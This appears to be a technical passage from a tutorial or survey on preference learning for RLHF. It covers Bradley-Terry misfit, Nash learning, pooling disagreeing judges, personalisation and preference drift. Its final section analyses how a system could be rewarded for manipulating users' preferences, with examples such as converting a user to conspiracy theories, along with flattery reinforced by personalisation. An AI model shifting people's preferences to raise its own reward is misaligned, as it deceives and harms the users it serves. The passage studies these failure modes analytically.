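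If no score fits, training finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones. The distance is the KL divergence between the true and predicted probabilities for each pair, averaged over all pairs and weighted by how often people compared each one. The scores therefore depend on which pairs were chosen for comparison.

If all three win rates in our cycle stay at 70% but people compare A with B 80 times and the other two pairs 10 times each, the fitted scores become 0.34 for A, 0 for C and −0.34 for B. The model then predicts that A beats C 58% of the time, although C beats A 70% of the time. With the same preferences, any of the three responses can come first, depending on which pair people compare most often. For example, B would come first if they compared B with C most often.

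Pukdee and colleagues confirmed in a simulation that more data doesn't remove this error. When the choices followed the Bradley-Terry model, increasing the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072 reduced the average error in the predicted probabilities from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points. The same increase reduced the error only from 10.2 to 6.6 points when the choices didn't follow the model, even though the scores got just as close to their best-fitting values.

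#### Margin and connectivity

Even when correct scores exist, the number of comparisons needed to learn them depends partly on the *margin*, the true gap between two scores. If the gap is 1 and the estimate is off by 0.8, the order is still right, but the same error could reverse a gap of 0.3.

*Connectivity* measures how well the compared pairs determine the score gaps for the pairs that matter later. Suppose people compare A with B 1,000 times and C with D 1,000 times, but B with C only 10 times. If the choices in each pair split almost evenly, the standard error is about 0.06 for the gap between A and B and about 0.64 for the gap between A and D. More comparisons of A with B would barely reduce the error for A and D.

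For neural networks, connectivity compares two kinds of disagreement between possible score functions. It is low if two functions can predict almost the same choices on the training pairs but give very different scores to the test responses. The paper combines margin and connectivity in a lower bound on accuracy. For any positive k,

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a true gap of at least k) − C / (k² λ)

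where λ is the connectivity and C shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. Halving λ doubles the second term, and so does dividing k by √2.

The researchers also trained four scoring layers, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset, and tested them all on UltraFeedback. A strong preference model supplied the correct answers.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
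|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margins but did better than the two datasets that emphasise safety, which fits the theory because SHP's connectivity is much higher. But four datasets are weak evidence. PKU-SafeRLHF was slightly more accurate than HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of being tested on its own kind of data.

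### What people judge in a stretch of behaviour

A score can also fail to describe people's choices because it measures the wrong quantity. Scoring a clip of robot behaviour by its *partial return*, the sum of the rewards at each step, assumes that people prefer the clip with more reward. Knox and colleagues argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that people instead judge clips by *regret*, which measures how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible.

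Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal and loses one point per step until it arrives. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts a 50% chance of preferring either. Yet almost anyone would prefer the first. If every move has a predictable result, the regret of a clip is

best total possible from the start − (reward collected + best total possible from the end)

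The first clip's regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, because the robot made no mistake. The second clip's regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, because the robot wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. With negative regret as each clip's score, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the first clip a 98% chance of being preferred.

Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted human choices better than partial return and produced learned rewards better aligned with what people wanted. They left tests with deep neural networks to later work. Regret is harder to use because calculating it requires the best total reward possible from each position, which changes whenever the learner revises its estimate of the reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes contrastive preference learning, which avoids this calculation by learning a policy directly from the choices.

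If people judge by regret but the developer fits partial return, the number learned for each step is its *advantage*, which is zero for the best action and negative for any other. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies what happens when a developer treats this number as a reward. In our example, each step towards the goal gets 0 and each step away gets −2. If these numbers are exact, the best policy doesn't change. But comparisons between clips of equal length don't reveal a constant added to every step. If the fit adds 0.1 per step and waiting has an advantage above −0.1, a robot can collect more reward by stopping just short of the goal than by reaching it.

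The two models agree when both stretches of behaviour start from the same position and run to the end of the task, and each action has a predictable result. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions, since adding a word to a text has a predictable result. The difference between the models therefore matters for clips of robots and unfinished work by agents, but not for ordinary comparisons of chatbot responses.

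### Looking for a policy that no other beats

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, do without scores. Their preference model takes a prompt and two responses and directly predicts the probability that a person prefers the first. Nothing prevents these probabilities from forming a cycle. The aim is then to find a policy that beats or ties every other policy on average:

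π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum, over all rivals π′, of P(π over π′)

This is a *Nash equilibrium* of a game where two policies compete for the judge's preference, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also calls such a policy a von Neumann winner.

In our cycle, a policy that always gives A loses to C 70% of the time. Always giving B loses to A just as often, as does always giving C to B. No rival wins more than half the time against a policy that gives each response a third of the time. Against that policy, A wins 50% of comparisons with A, 70% with B and 30% with C, for an average of 50%, and B and C also average 50%. Bradley-Terry scores don't lead to this policy, because all three scores are equal and the KL penalty therefore keeps the policy at its starting point. If the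 starting point was 80% A, 10% B and 10% C, a rival that always gives C would win 64% of the time.

The unbeatable policy's probabilities change if the win rates are unequal. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. The unbeatable policy then gives A with probability 2/7, B with 1/7 and C with 4/7. With equal numbers of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model gives A the highest score, so a policy trained without a penalty would always give A and lose to C 60% of the time.

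Nash learning can help even when preferences contain no cycles. If one response beats all the others, the unbeatable policy always gives that response. In Xing's example, it would pick A, which beats both other responses, while Bradley-Terry scores would favour B.

Average scores can also mislead even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Suppose one policy always writes responses that score 0, and another writes responses that score −1 three-quarters of the time and 5 the rest of the time. The second policy has the higher average score, 0.5, but people prefer its responses to the first policy's only 45% of the time. A developer would therefore choose the second policy based on average score and the first based on win rate.

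#### Finding the equilibrium

Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty for each player:

P(π over π′) − τ KL(π, π_ref) + τ KL(π′, π_ref)

Here τ is the weight of the penalty. This game provably has exactly one equilibrium, but it can be hard to find by simple self-play. In our cycle, a policy that mostly gives A learns to give C to beat A, then B to beat C, then A to beat B, and it may keep repeating these steps.

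Their algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the policy against a blend m of the current policy and the reference policy:

m(y) ∝ π(y)^(1 − ητ) × π_ref(y)^(ητ)

new π(y) ∝ m(y) × exp(η P(y over m))

The symbol ∝ means that we rescale the values to add up to 1, and η is the step size. Each update makes responses that beat the blend more likely, and the blend pulls the policy towards the reference. If the step size shrinks suitably, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after T steps is at most 8 / (τ² (T + 1)). The final policy approaches the equilibrium, so we don't need to store earlier policies and average them. The proof covers policies with a separate probability for each response, not neural networks.

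For a language model, the policy generates one response and the blend generates another. The training signal is the predicted chance that the policy's response is preferred to the blend's, minus one half and minus the usual penalty.

The researchers tested several versions on the Reddit summarisation task, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The best version used a blend that gave the reference policy a 12.5% weight. It beat their RLHF policy 59.8% of the time and the self-play policy 59.2%. A policy trained only to beat the fixed reference policy won 14.8% of its comparisons with the RLHF policy.

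This doesn't establish that Nash learning is better. Munos and colleagues say that a fair comparison is difficult because the methods rely on different learned models, and that they had not tuned the settings carefully. They also used no human judges for the evaluation. RLHF beat self-play, self-play beat a version that averaged past policies, and that version beat RLHF. Each won only about 51% of the time, so this cycle may well be noise.

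#### Costs and a middle way

A pairwise model needs more computation than one that scores each response separately. Sixteen responses require 16 scores but 120 pairwise predictions, and Nash-MD needs a second response for every training comparison. Training can also be unstable. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that simple self-play is equivalent to running IPO on fresh responses and may not converge, and it adds a stabilising step. If preferences are cyclic, the unbeatable policy has to choose randomly among responses, so users who ask the same question may get quite different answers.

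A pairwise model depends less than a single-score model on which pairs people happened to compare. With unlimited data, it predicts the true win rate for each pair, however often the other pairs appear, though it will still be less accurate on rare pairs when data is limited.

The general preference model, which *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds on, keeps some of the economy of scores. It gives each response a short list of numbers instead of one. With two numbers per response, the log-odds that y beats z can be

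y₁z₂ − y₂z₁

Swapping the responses reverses the sign, as it should. To represent our cycle, we can place A, B and C equally spaced around a circle of radius 0.99. The formula gives log-odds of 0.85 for A over B, B over C and C over A, a win rate of 70% for each. The network reads each response only once, and comparing two responses takes a simple calculation.

### The case for keeping scores

Bakshi and colleagues found that general preference models predicted new Arena votes almost no better than Bradley-Terry scores did. Their correction for related models needed only four to six extra parameters and improved predictions mostly by handling ties better, but it hardly changed the order of the leaderboard. These results and the small cyclic part that Xing measured make scores a sensible default for ranking language models.

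There is much less evidence about responses to a single prompt, which are what a reward model scores. Arena's votes average over many prompts, and Bakshi and colleagues only hypothesize that similar responses cause the same misfit within a single prompt.

A developer could check this with an ordinary budget. Suppose the policy writes three responses to each of 300 prompts and people judge every pair ten times, for a total of 9,000 judgements. Ten judgements per pair are too few to tell whether any one triple fits the Bradley-Terry model. But if the model is right and few pairs are very one-sided, the likelihood-ratio statistic, which was 4.94 for our cycle, should average about 1 over all the prompts. The standard error of that average would be only about 0.08, so an average of 1.5 would be clear evidence that the model doesn't fit. The developer would then have to find out whether the cause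 is cyclic preferences, similar responses or disagreement between judges before deciding whether a pairwise model is worth using.

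## Learning from people who disagree and from preferences that change

Choices can fail to fit a single score for each response even when every judge is consistent. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If each pair gets 100 comparisons, A beats B 60 times, A beats C 60 times, and B beats C every time.

A majority prefers A to each of its rivals. But B has the most total wins, with 140 to A's 120 and C's 40, so the Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first. The scores are 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. Under these scores, B should beat A 58% of the time, but A actually wins 60% of their comparisons.

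Now suppose people compare A with B 1,000 times and the other two pairs 100 times each. The top two scores swap, with A at 1.55 and B at 1.24, although nobody has changed their mind. The order flips once people compare A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. Uncertainty sampling could cause this because it would keep choosing A and B, the most evenly matched pair.

### Pooling works like a vote

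The result with equal numbers of comparisons matches the *Borda count*, a voting rule named after the 18th-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. With three candidates, it gives two points for each first place on a ballot, one for each second place and none for a last place. For every 100 voters in our example, A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40. These totals equal the numbers of wins because an option gets one point for each rival it beats on a ballot.

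Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this always happens when people compare every pair equally often. Since the fit matches each option's predicted wins to its actual wins, an option with more wins has to get a higher score. The researchers use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a choice but isn't in the preference model's input, such as the judge's identity, the instructions the judge followed or the date.

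They give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to university. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% who need it and −1 point to everyone else. Including it gains an average of 1.2 points per student, but an answer that includes it loses 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

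Borda voting also rewards strategic lying. In our example, if just over a third of the first group claimed to prefer C to B, A would come first because B would win fewer comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that labellers could influence a preference model in the same way.

### Should B come first?

Borda's contemporary Condorcet held that an option should win if it beats every rival head to head, which would make A the winner. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) applies a version of this rule to preference models: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the scores should produce that ranking. The paper shows that the Bradley-Terry fit can break this rule, as it does here, even with equal numbers of comparisons.

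A much weaker rule is that if everyone prefers one response to another, the first should get the higher score. The Bradley-Terry fit satisfies this rule when each response has its own free score. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a theorem showing that the fit can violate the rule when scores are weighted sums of features. The proof uses two responses with almost identical features. Ranking them wrongly adds very little to the fitting error and can improve predictions for other pairs, so the fit may do it. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes another way of fitting the weights, which violates both rules less often than the Bradley-Terry fit.

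One can argue for B because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of people rank A last. Majority rule also ignores how much people care. Suppose the larger group values A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, and the smaller group values B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0. The average value is 0.94 for B and 0.60 for A. If instead the larger group values B at 0.1, and the smaller group values C at 0.9 and A at 0.8, the averages are 0.46 for B and 0.92 for A. The rankings, and therefore the comparisons, are the same in both cases.

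Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options by their average value across people from pooled comparisons, however many it gets. Pooling does recover this ranking when individual opinions vary around the average in the same way for every option. This condition fails when some options divide people more than others.

A compromise can also be mediocre. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which three equally large groups judge summaries. One group strongly favours long summaries, another strongly favours short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones.

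| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group's score | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group's score | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third group's score | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

If each group chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, the medium summary beats each of the others 50.3% of the time. Pooling the groups' choices therefore ranks it first, although it has the lowest average score.

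B's win depends on C, which is harder to defend. If A and B were the only options, A would win 60 to 40. Adding C, which everyone ranks below B, puts B first, and adding near-copies of C increases B's lead. A policy that generates many similar weak responses could therefore change which strong response wins. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss can prevent copies from having this effect.

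In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising one response's share of the sampled responses from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two responses DPO prefers, even with unlimited data. They found a similar effect in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider buying an electric car. They estimated scores for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. Pooling the groups put the third of the four answers first, although no group ranked it first, and a moderate change in how often each answer appeared in comparisons gave a different winner. They selected this question as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are. According to Stanford's course on learning from preferences, technical decisions of this kind are also decisions about whose preferences count.

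#### How much pooling can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the worst-case loss by dividing the best achievable average value by the average a method achieves. They put everyone's values on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that a person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with the gap in value multiplied by a constant k. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a ratio much below k/2. When k is 5, a method can therefore guarantee at most about 40% of the best achievable average.

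Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other beats, achieves this guarantee however people sample the pairs and however far the policy may move from the reference policy. The worst case for RLHF grows exponentially with k when the KL divergence is limited. It has no upper bound if the two responses in each pair are not sampled independently. These worst cases use specially constructed populations, so we can't infer from them how RLHF does with ordinary users. Nash learning can also miss the best average. In our example, it would choose A, which gives only 64% of the best average under the first set of values.

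Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy should aim for the highest average score across people. Adding 5 points to all of one group's scores would not change any of its choices, so it should not change the best policy. Under their assumptions, only weighted averages satisfy this kind of requirement, and they see no good reason to weight people unequally. One problem with averaging is that noisy choices shrink the fitted gaps between scores, so a careless judge has less influence.

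### What single choices can't reveal about people

A developer who wants to treat the two groups separately first has to find them. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that one choice between two options per person may not be enough to do this, even with infinitely many people. Suppose half the population gives long answers a score of 2, medium ones 0 and short ones −2, while the other half has the opposite scores. Choices between any two lengths then split 50-50, as they would if nobody cared about length.

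Asking each person to pick a favourite out of three solves this problem. The divided population picks the medium answer only 12% of the time, while an indifferent one would pick it 33% of the time. The researchers use a theorem from econometrics to show that one such choice per person can reveal the whole distribution of preferences, provided that scores are weighted sums of known features, the options vary enough and the options a person sees don't depend on that person's preferences.

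Pairs can be enough in simpler cases. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that unlimited comparisons almost always determine the scores of two groups that each follow the Bradley-Terry model. Fang and colleagues add that this requires at least five options and comparisons of every pair. The exceptions include groups whose preferences are exact mirror images, as in the example with answer lengths. Separating groups that are nearly mirror images would presumably take a very large amount of data.

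Disagreement may have causes other than group differences. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) distinguish lasting differences between people, momentary noise, and ties hidden by having to pick one option, all of which can produce the same 50-50 result.

| Cause of the 50-50 result | Two people disagree | One person gives different answers when asked twice | People choose "no preference" if they can |
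|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary noise | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two opposed groups | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone sees a tie | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Anonymous forced choices show only how much answers vary overall. Repeating some questions to the same people shows how much each person's own answers vary, and the difference between the two measures lasting disagreement between people. Allowing people to abstain also shows how often they decline to choose. In simulations, a rule for deciding whether to average the answers, personalise the policy or ask more questions did little better than guessing with anonymous choices alone. It became reliable only with both repeated questions and abstentions. With real people, the repeats would have to be far enough apart that nobody remembers their first answer, because memory makes people look more consistent than they are.

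Removing a few bad judges is unlikely to solve the problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each person's judgements of harm varied between questions on the same theme. Most people were more consistent than chance, but consistency varied gradually across people, with no clear division between good and bad judges.

### Scores with a spread

Some methods treat all disagreement as error. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (Xue, An and colleagues, 2023) smooths out differences between judges and tests this method with 100 simulated judges who made different kinds of mistakes but shared the same true reward. Smoothing works for careless judges but would erase real differences in taste.

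Siththaranjan and colleagues instead train a model to show where people disagree. In one version, each response gets a typical score m and a spread d:

P(A over B) = Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(d(A)² + d(B)²))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If A's typical score is 1 point higher than B's and both spreads are 0.5, A wins 92% of the time. If A's spread rises to 2, A wins only 69% of the time. This spread describes differences between judgements, so it should remain even with unlimited data, unlike the disagreement in an ensemble.

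The researchers tested the idea on HH-RLHF, where some labellers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which criterion each labeller had used. The text of the responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on helpfulness judgements and 77% when it was trained only on harmlessness judgements. This fell to 53% when it was trained on both, which indicated that the model was missing information that affected the judgements.

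They also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. An ordinary preference model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response above a safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. A model that predicted a distribution of scores for each response did worse, at 32.1%, when the researchers used the average score. When they instead used the score that only 1% of the distribution fell below, the rate dropped to 13.4%. With this scoring, the model picked the more helpful response in 66.2% of ordinary pairs, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

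The researchers didn't train a policy with these scores, so they measured only which prepared response the model scored highest. Using the lowest plausible score also gives something like a veto to whoever dislikes a response most. That makes sense for dangerous instructions, but for jokes or poems it could favour inoffensive responses that nobody especially enjoys.

### Groups of judges

A spread shows that people disagree but not who holds which view. Chidambaram and colleagues look for groups of judges by training several policies at once with DPO, one for each group. The algorithm first calculates how likely each judge is to belong to each group, based on how well that group's policy predicts the judge's choices. It then retrains every policy, weighting each judge's choices by these probabilities, and repeats both steps.

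Suppose a judge belongs to one of two equally large groups. The first group's policy assigns a probability of 70% to each choice the judge makes, and the second group's policy assigns 40%. The judge has a 64% chance of belonging to the first group after one choice and a 94% chance after five. Recording which choices came from the same person therefore helps identify that person's group, even without knowing the person's name.

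Two experiments with simulated people showed only small gains in accuracy over a single policy. The first simulated 1,500 people from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, using real survey results from those countries, and each person answered 32 questions. With the best policy for each country, the method predicted an average of 73.5% of choices correctly, compared with 73.0% for a single policy. In the second experiment, people had one of three invented personalities, two of them exact opposites, and each person made only one choice. Accuracy averaged 60% when people chose from three options and 57% when they chose from two, which was no better than a single policy.

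If the developer can release only one policy, the researchers suggest minimising the largest *regret*. A group's regret is how much worse off it is than under its own best policy. In the experiment with four countries, this reduced the largest regret from 3.18 with ordinary DPO to 1.73. Maximising the lowest group score instead has the problem that adding 5 points to all of one group's scores can change which group looks worst off, whereas it doesn't change any group's regret.

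### A model of each person

People in the same group still differ, so a model can give each person a separate score function. A shared network learns features of responses, such as length or formality, from everybody's comparisons, and each person has a short list of weights for those features. Chidambaram and colleagues show that a person's choice probabilities determine the weights once the compared pairs differ in at least as many independent ways as there are weights. The list therefore has to be short, because a model with thousands of weights per person would need thousands of pairs from each user.

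When a user has made only a few comparisons, it also helps to start from what is typical of the population. Suppose people's weights on brevity follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a new user picks the shorter response in four of five pairs that differ by one unit of brevity. The ordinary fit would give this user a weight of ln 4, or 1.39, and predict an 80% chance of choosing the shorter response. Taking the population into account lowers the weight to 0.68 and the prediction to 66%. If the user instead picks the shorter response in 40 of 50 such pairs, the weight rises to 1.24 and the prediction to about 78%.

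Personalisation helps more when people differ more. Chidambaram and colleagues also trained a separate policy for each type of person, using plenty of data labelled with the correct types. This raised average accuracy from 57% to 75% for the invented personalities, but only from 73% to 74% for the four countries. A developer could run the same check with a small group of known users before committing to a personalised system.

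Shirali and colleagues found that a little information about judges can also improve a single policy. Two choices from the same person help them estimate how much preferences vary across the population, and they use this estimate to correct DPO's objective approximately. If every type of person answers every pair, they can correct it exactly, but only with the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that any DPO-like loss that finds the best policy must discard the other pairs. Separate preference models can use all the data, but they take more computation to train and more memory to store.

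There are also reasons not to personalise everything. Shirali and colleagues mention truth and safety as cases where a common standard may matter more than individual taste. A personal model could also make flattery worse, because a user who always picks the response that agrees with them will train the model to agree.

### Preferences that change over time

One person's preferences can change over time, so their earlier and later choices can conflict much as two people's choices do. Suppose a user prefers short answers 70% of the time in one month and 30% of the time in the next. If both months have the same number of comparisons, pooling them gives 50%, which is wrong for both months. Halving the weight of the older month gives (0.5 × 70 + 30) / 1.5, or about 43%, which is closer to the current 30% but still well above it.

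#### Detecting drift

The simplest way to check whether preferences have changed is to ask about the same pairs again. With 100 comparisons a month, a drop from 70% to 30% is about six standard errors, so random variation can't plausibly explain it. A drop from 55% to 45% is only 1.4 standard errors. A developer would need about 400 comparisons each month to have a good chance of detecting a change that small.

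A study of whether preferences change has to use the same pairs each time, because a policy's responses and users' prompts also change from month to month. It should use the same judges too. In the example at the start of this section, if the first group shrinks from 60% to 45% of the judges, the majority switches from A to B even though nobody has changed their mind. Asking some of the original judges again would distinguish a change of opinion from a change of judges.

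#### Forgetting and noise

Forgetting old comparisons reduces the error from drift but increases the error from chance, because fewer comparisons count. Suppose 100 people judge a pair every month, the true share who prefer one option is near 50%, and each comparison loses a fixed fraction of its weight every month. The table shows the typical error in percentage points when the true share moves by 1 point a month and when it moves by 0.1.

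| Weight kept after each month | Error from chance | Total error, drift of 1 point | Total error, drift of 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (latest month only) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 9.1 | 1.5 |

Of the three, keeping 50% is best when preferences drift quickly, and keeping 90% is best when they drift slowly. A fixed rate of forgetting therefore can't suit every question, since tastes in tone may change quickly while people go on preferring correct arithmetic.

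Elo's rule with a fixed step size also gives recent results more weight. A more flexible method lets each score change over time, and Fang and colleagues list several extensions of the Bradley-Terry model that do this. A common version assumes that a score changes by a random amount between months and estimates the new score from the old estimate and the new comparisons. Suppose our example has 100 comparisons in each month, and the gap between the scores for short and long answers typically changes by 0.5 a month. The estimate for the second month is then about 35%. If the gap typically changes by only 0.1, the estimate is 48%, because the model treats more of the difference between months as chance.

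A neural preference model can also take the date of each comparison as an input, which could in some cases distinguish disagreement between people from changes in their preferences. The model will still need new comparisons, because it has no direct evidence about what people will want next month.

### When the system changes what people want

All these methods treat a change in preferences as something the system should adapt to. That may be a mistake if the system caused the change. If a chatbot persuaded the user in our example to stop wanting short answers, giving recent choices more weight would reward the chatbot for that persuasion.

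*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning to let a person's reward function change at each step, partly because of what the system does. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. Bob gives the first one −100 points, but seeing it turns him into a believer, and he gives each later one 100 points. If the system adds up Bob's judgements as he makes them, it gets a higher total by changing him than by leaving him alone, as long as the interaction lasts at least three steps.

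Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would prevent this. But if Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the developer recorded those preferences, the system would work to keep him believing them. Retraining in rounds may not help, because Bob would keep asking for more of the same.

Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows that a system can also harm people by giving them what they first wanted. Derek longs to be a poet, and his assistant can encourage him to become one. Once he is a poet, he hates it. A system that follows his original wishes will make him a poet and keep him one, which loses 10 points per step by his new judgement.

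Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a weakness in each.

| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The person at the start | Can lock in old preferences or leave the later person unhappy |
| The person as they would have become without the system | Can't use improvements in judgement that the system makes possible |
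| The person at each moment, if the system leaves their preferences to develop naturally | May leave the system with almost nothing it can do |
| The person at each moment, with a system that looks only one step ahead | Still allows influence that pays off at once, and limits what the system can do |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version of the person, none of whom may be worse off than without the system | Often permits only doing nothing |

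They compare ordinary RLHF for chatbots to the second objective, because people judge a response after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't reliably help. A system that looks only one step ahead has no reason to convert Bob, but it may show clickbait because it ignores the trust it will lose later. A longer horizon takes that loss into account but also makes slow persuasion worthwhile.

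These are small invented examples in which the researchers know every reward function and how it changes. They prove that each objective can fail, but they don't measure how often real systems change people's preferences. To do that, a developer could randomly assign some users to an older version of the system, or to none, and ask both groups about the same pairs over time. If only the users of the new version change their preferences, the new version is the likely cause.

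#### The earlier or the later preferences

Suppose Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. One reason to follow her later preference is that she has to live with the decision, and people often judge better with experience. But she made the rule for exactly this situation, which could be a reason to follow her earlier preference. That reason is stronger if the assistant spent the time between the two requests soothing her worries about her health, because it then partly caused her new preference.

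A third position is that a change in preference should be judged by how it happened. Carroll and colleagues note that a good teacher or therapist also changes what people want, and that the same mathematics can describe education and manipulation. They doubt that any formula will settle which changes are legitimate, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without solving the problem.

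A developer could at least collect evidence that ordinary comparisons leave out, by asking users beforehand which changes in their preferences they would welcome and asking again afterwards. If a user approves of a change both times, the developer does not have to choose between the user's earlier and later preferences. If the user approves only afterwards, the developer still has to decide whether the user has learned something or has just been persuaded by the system.
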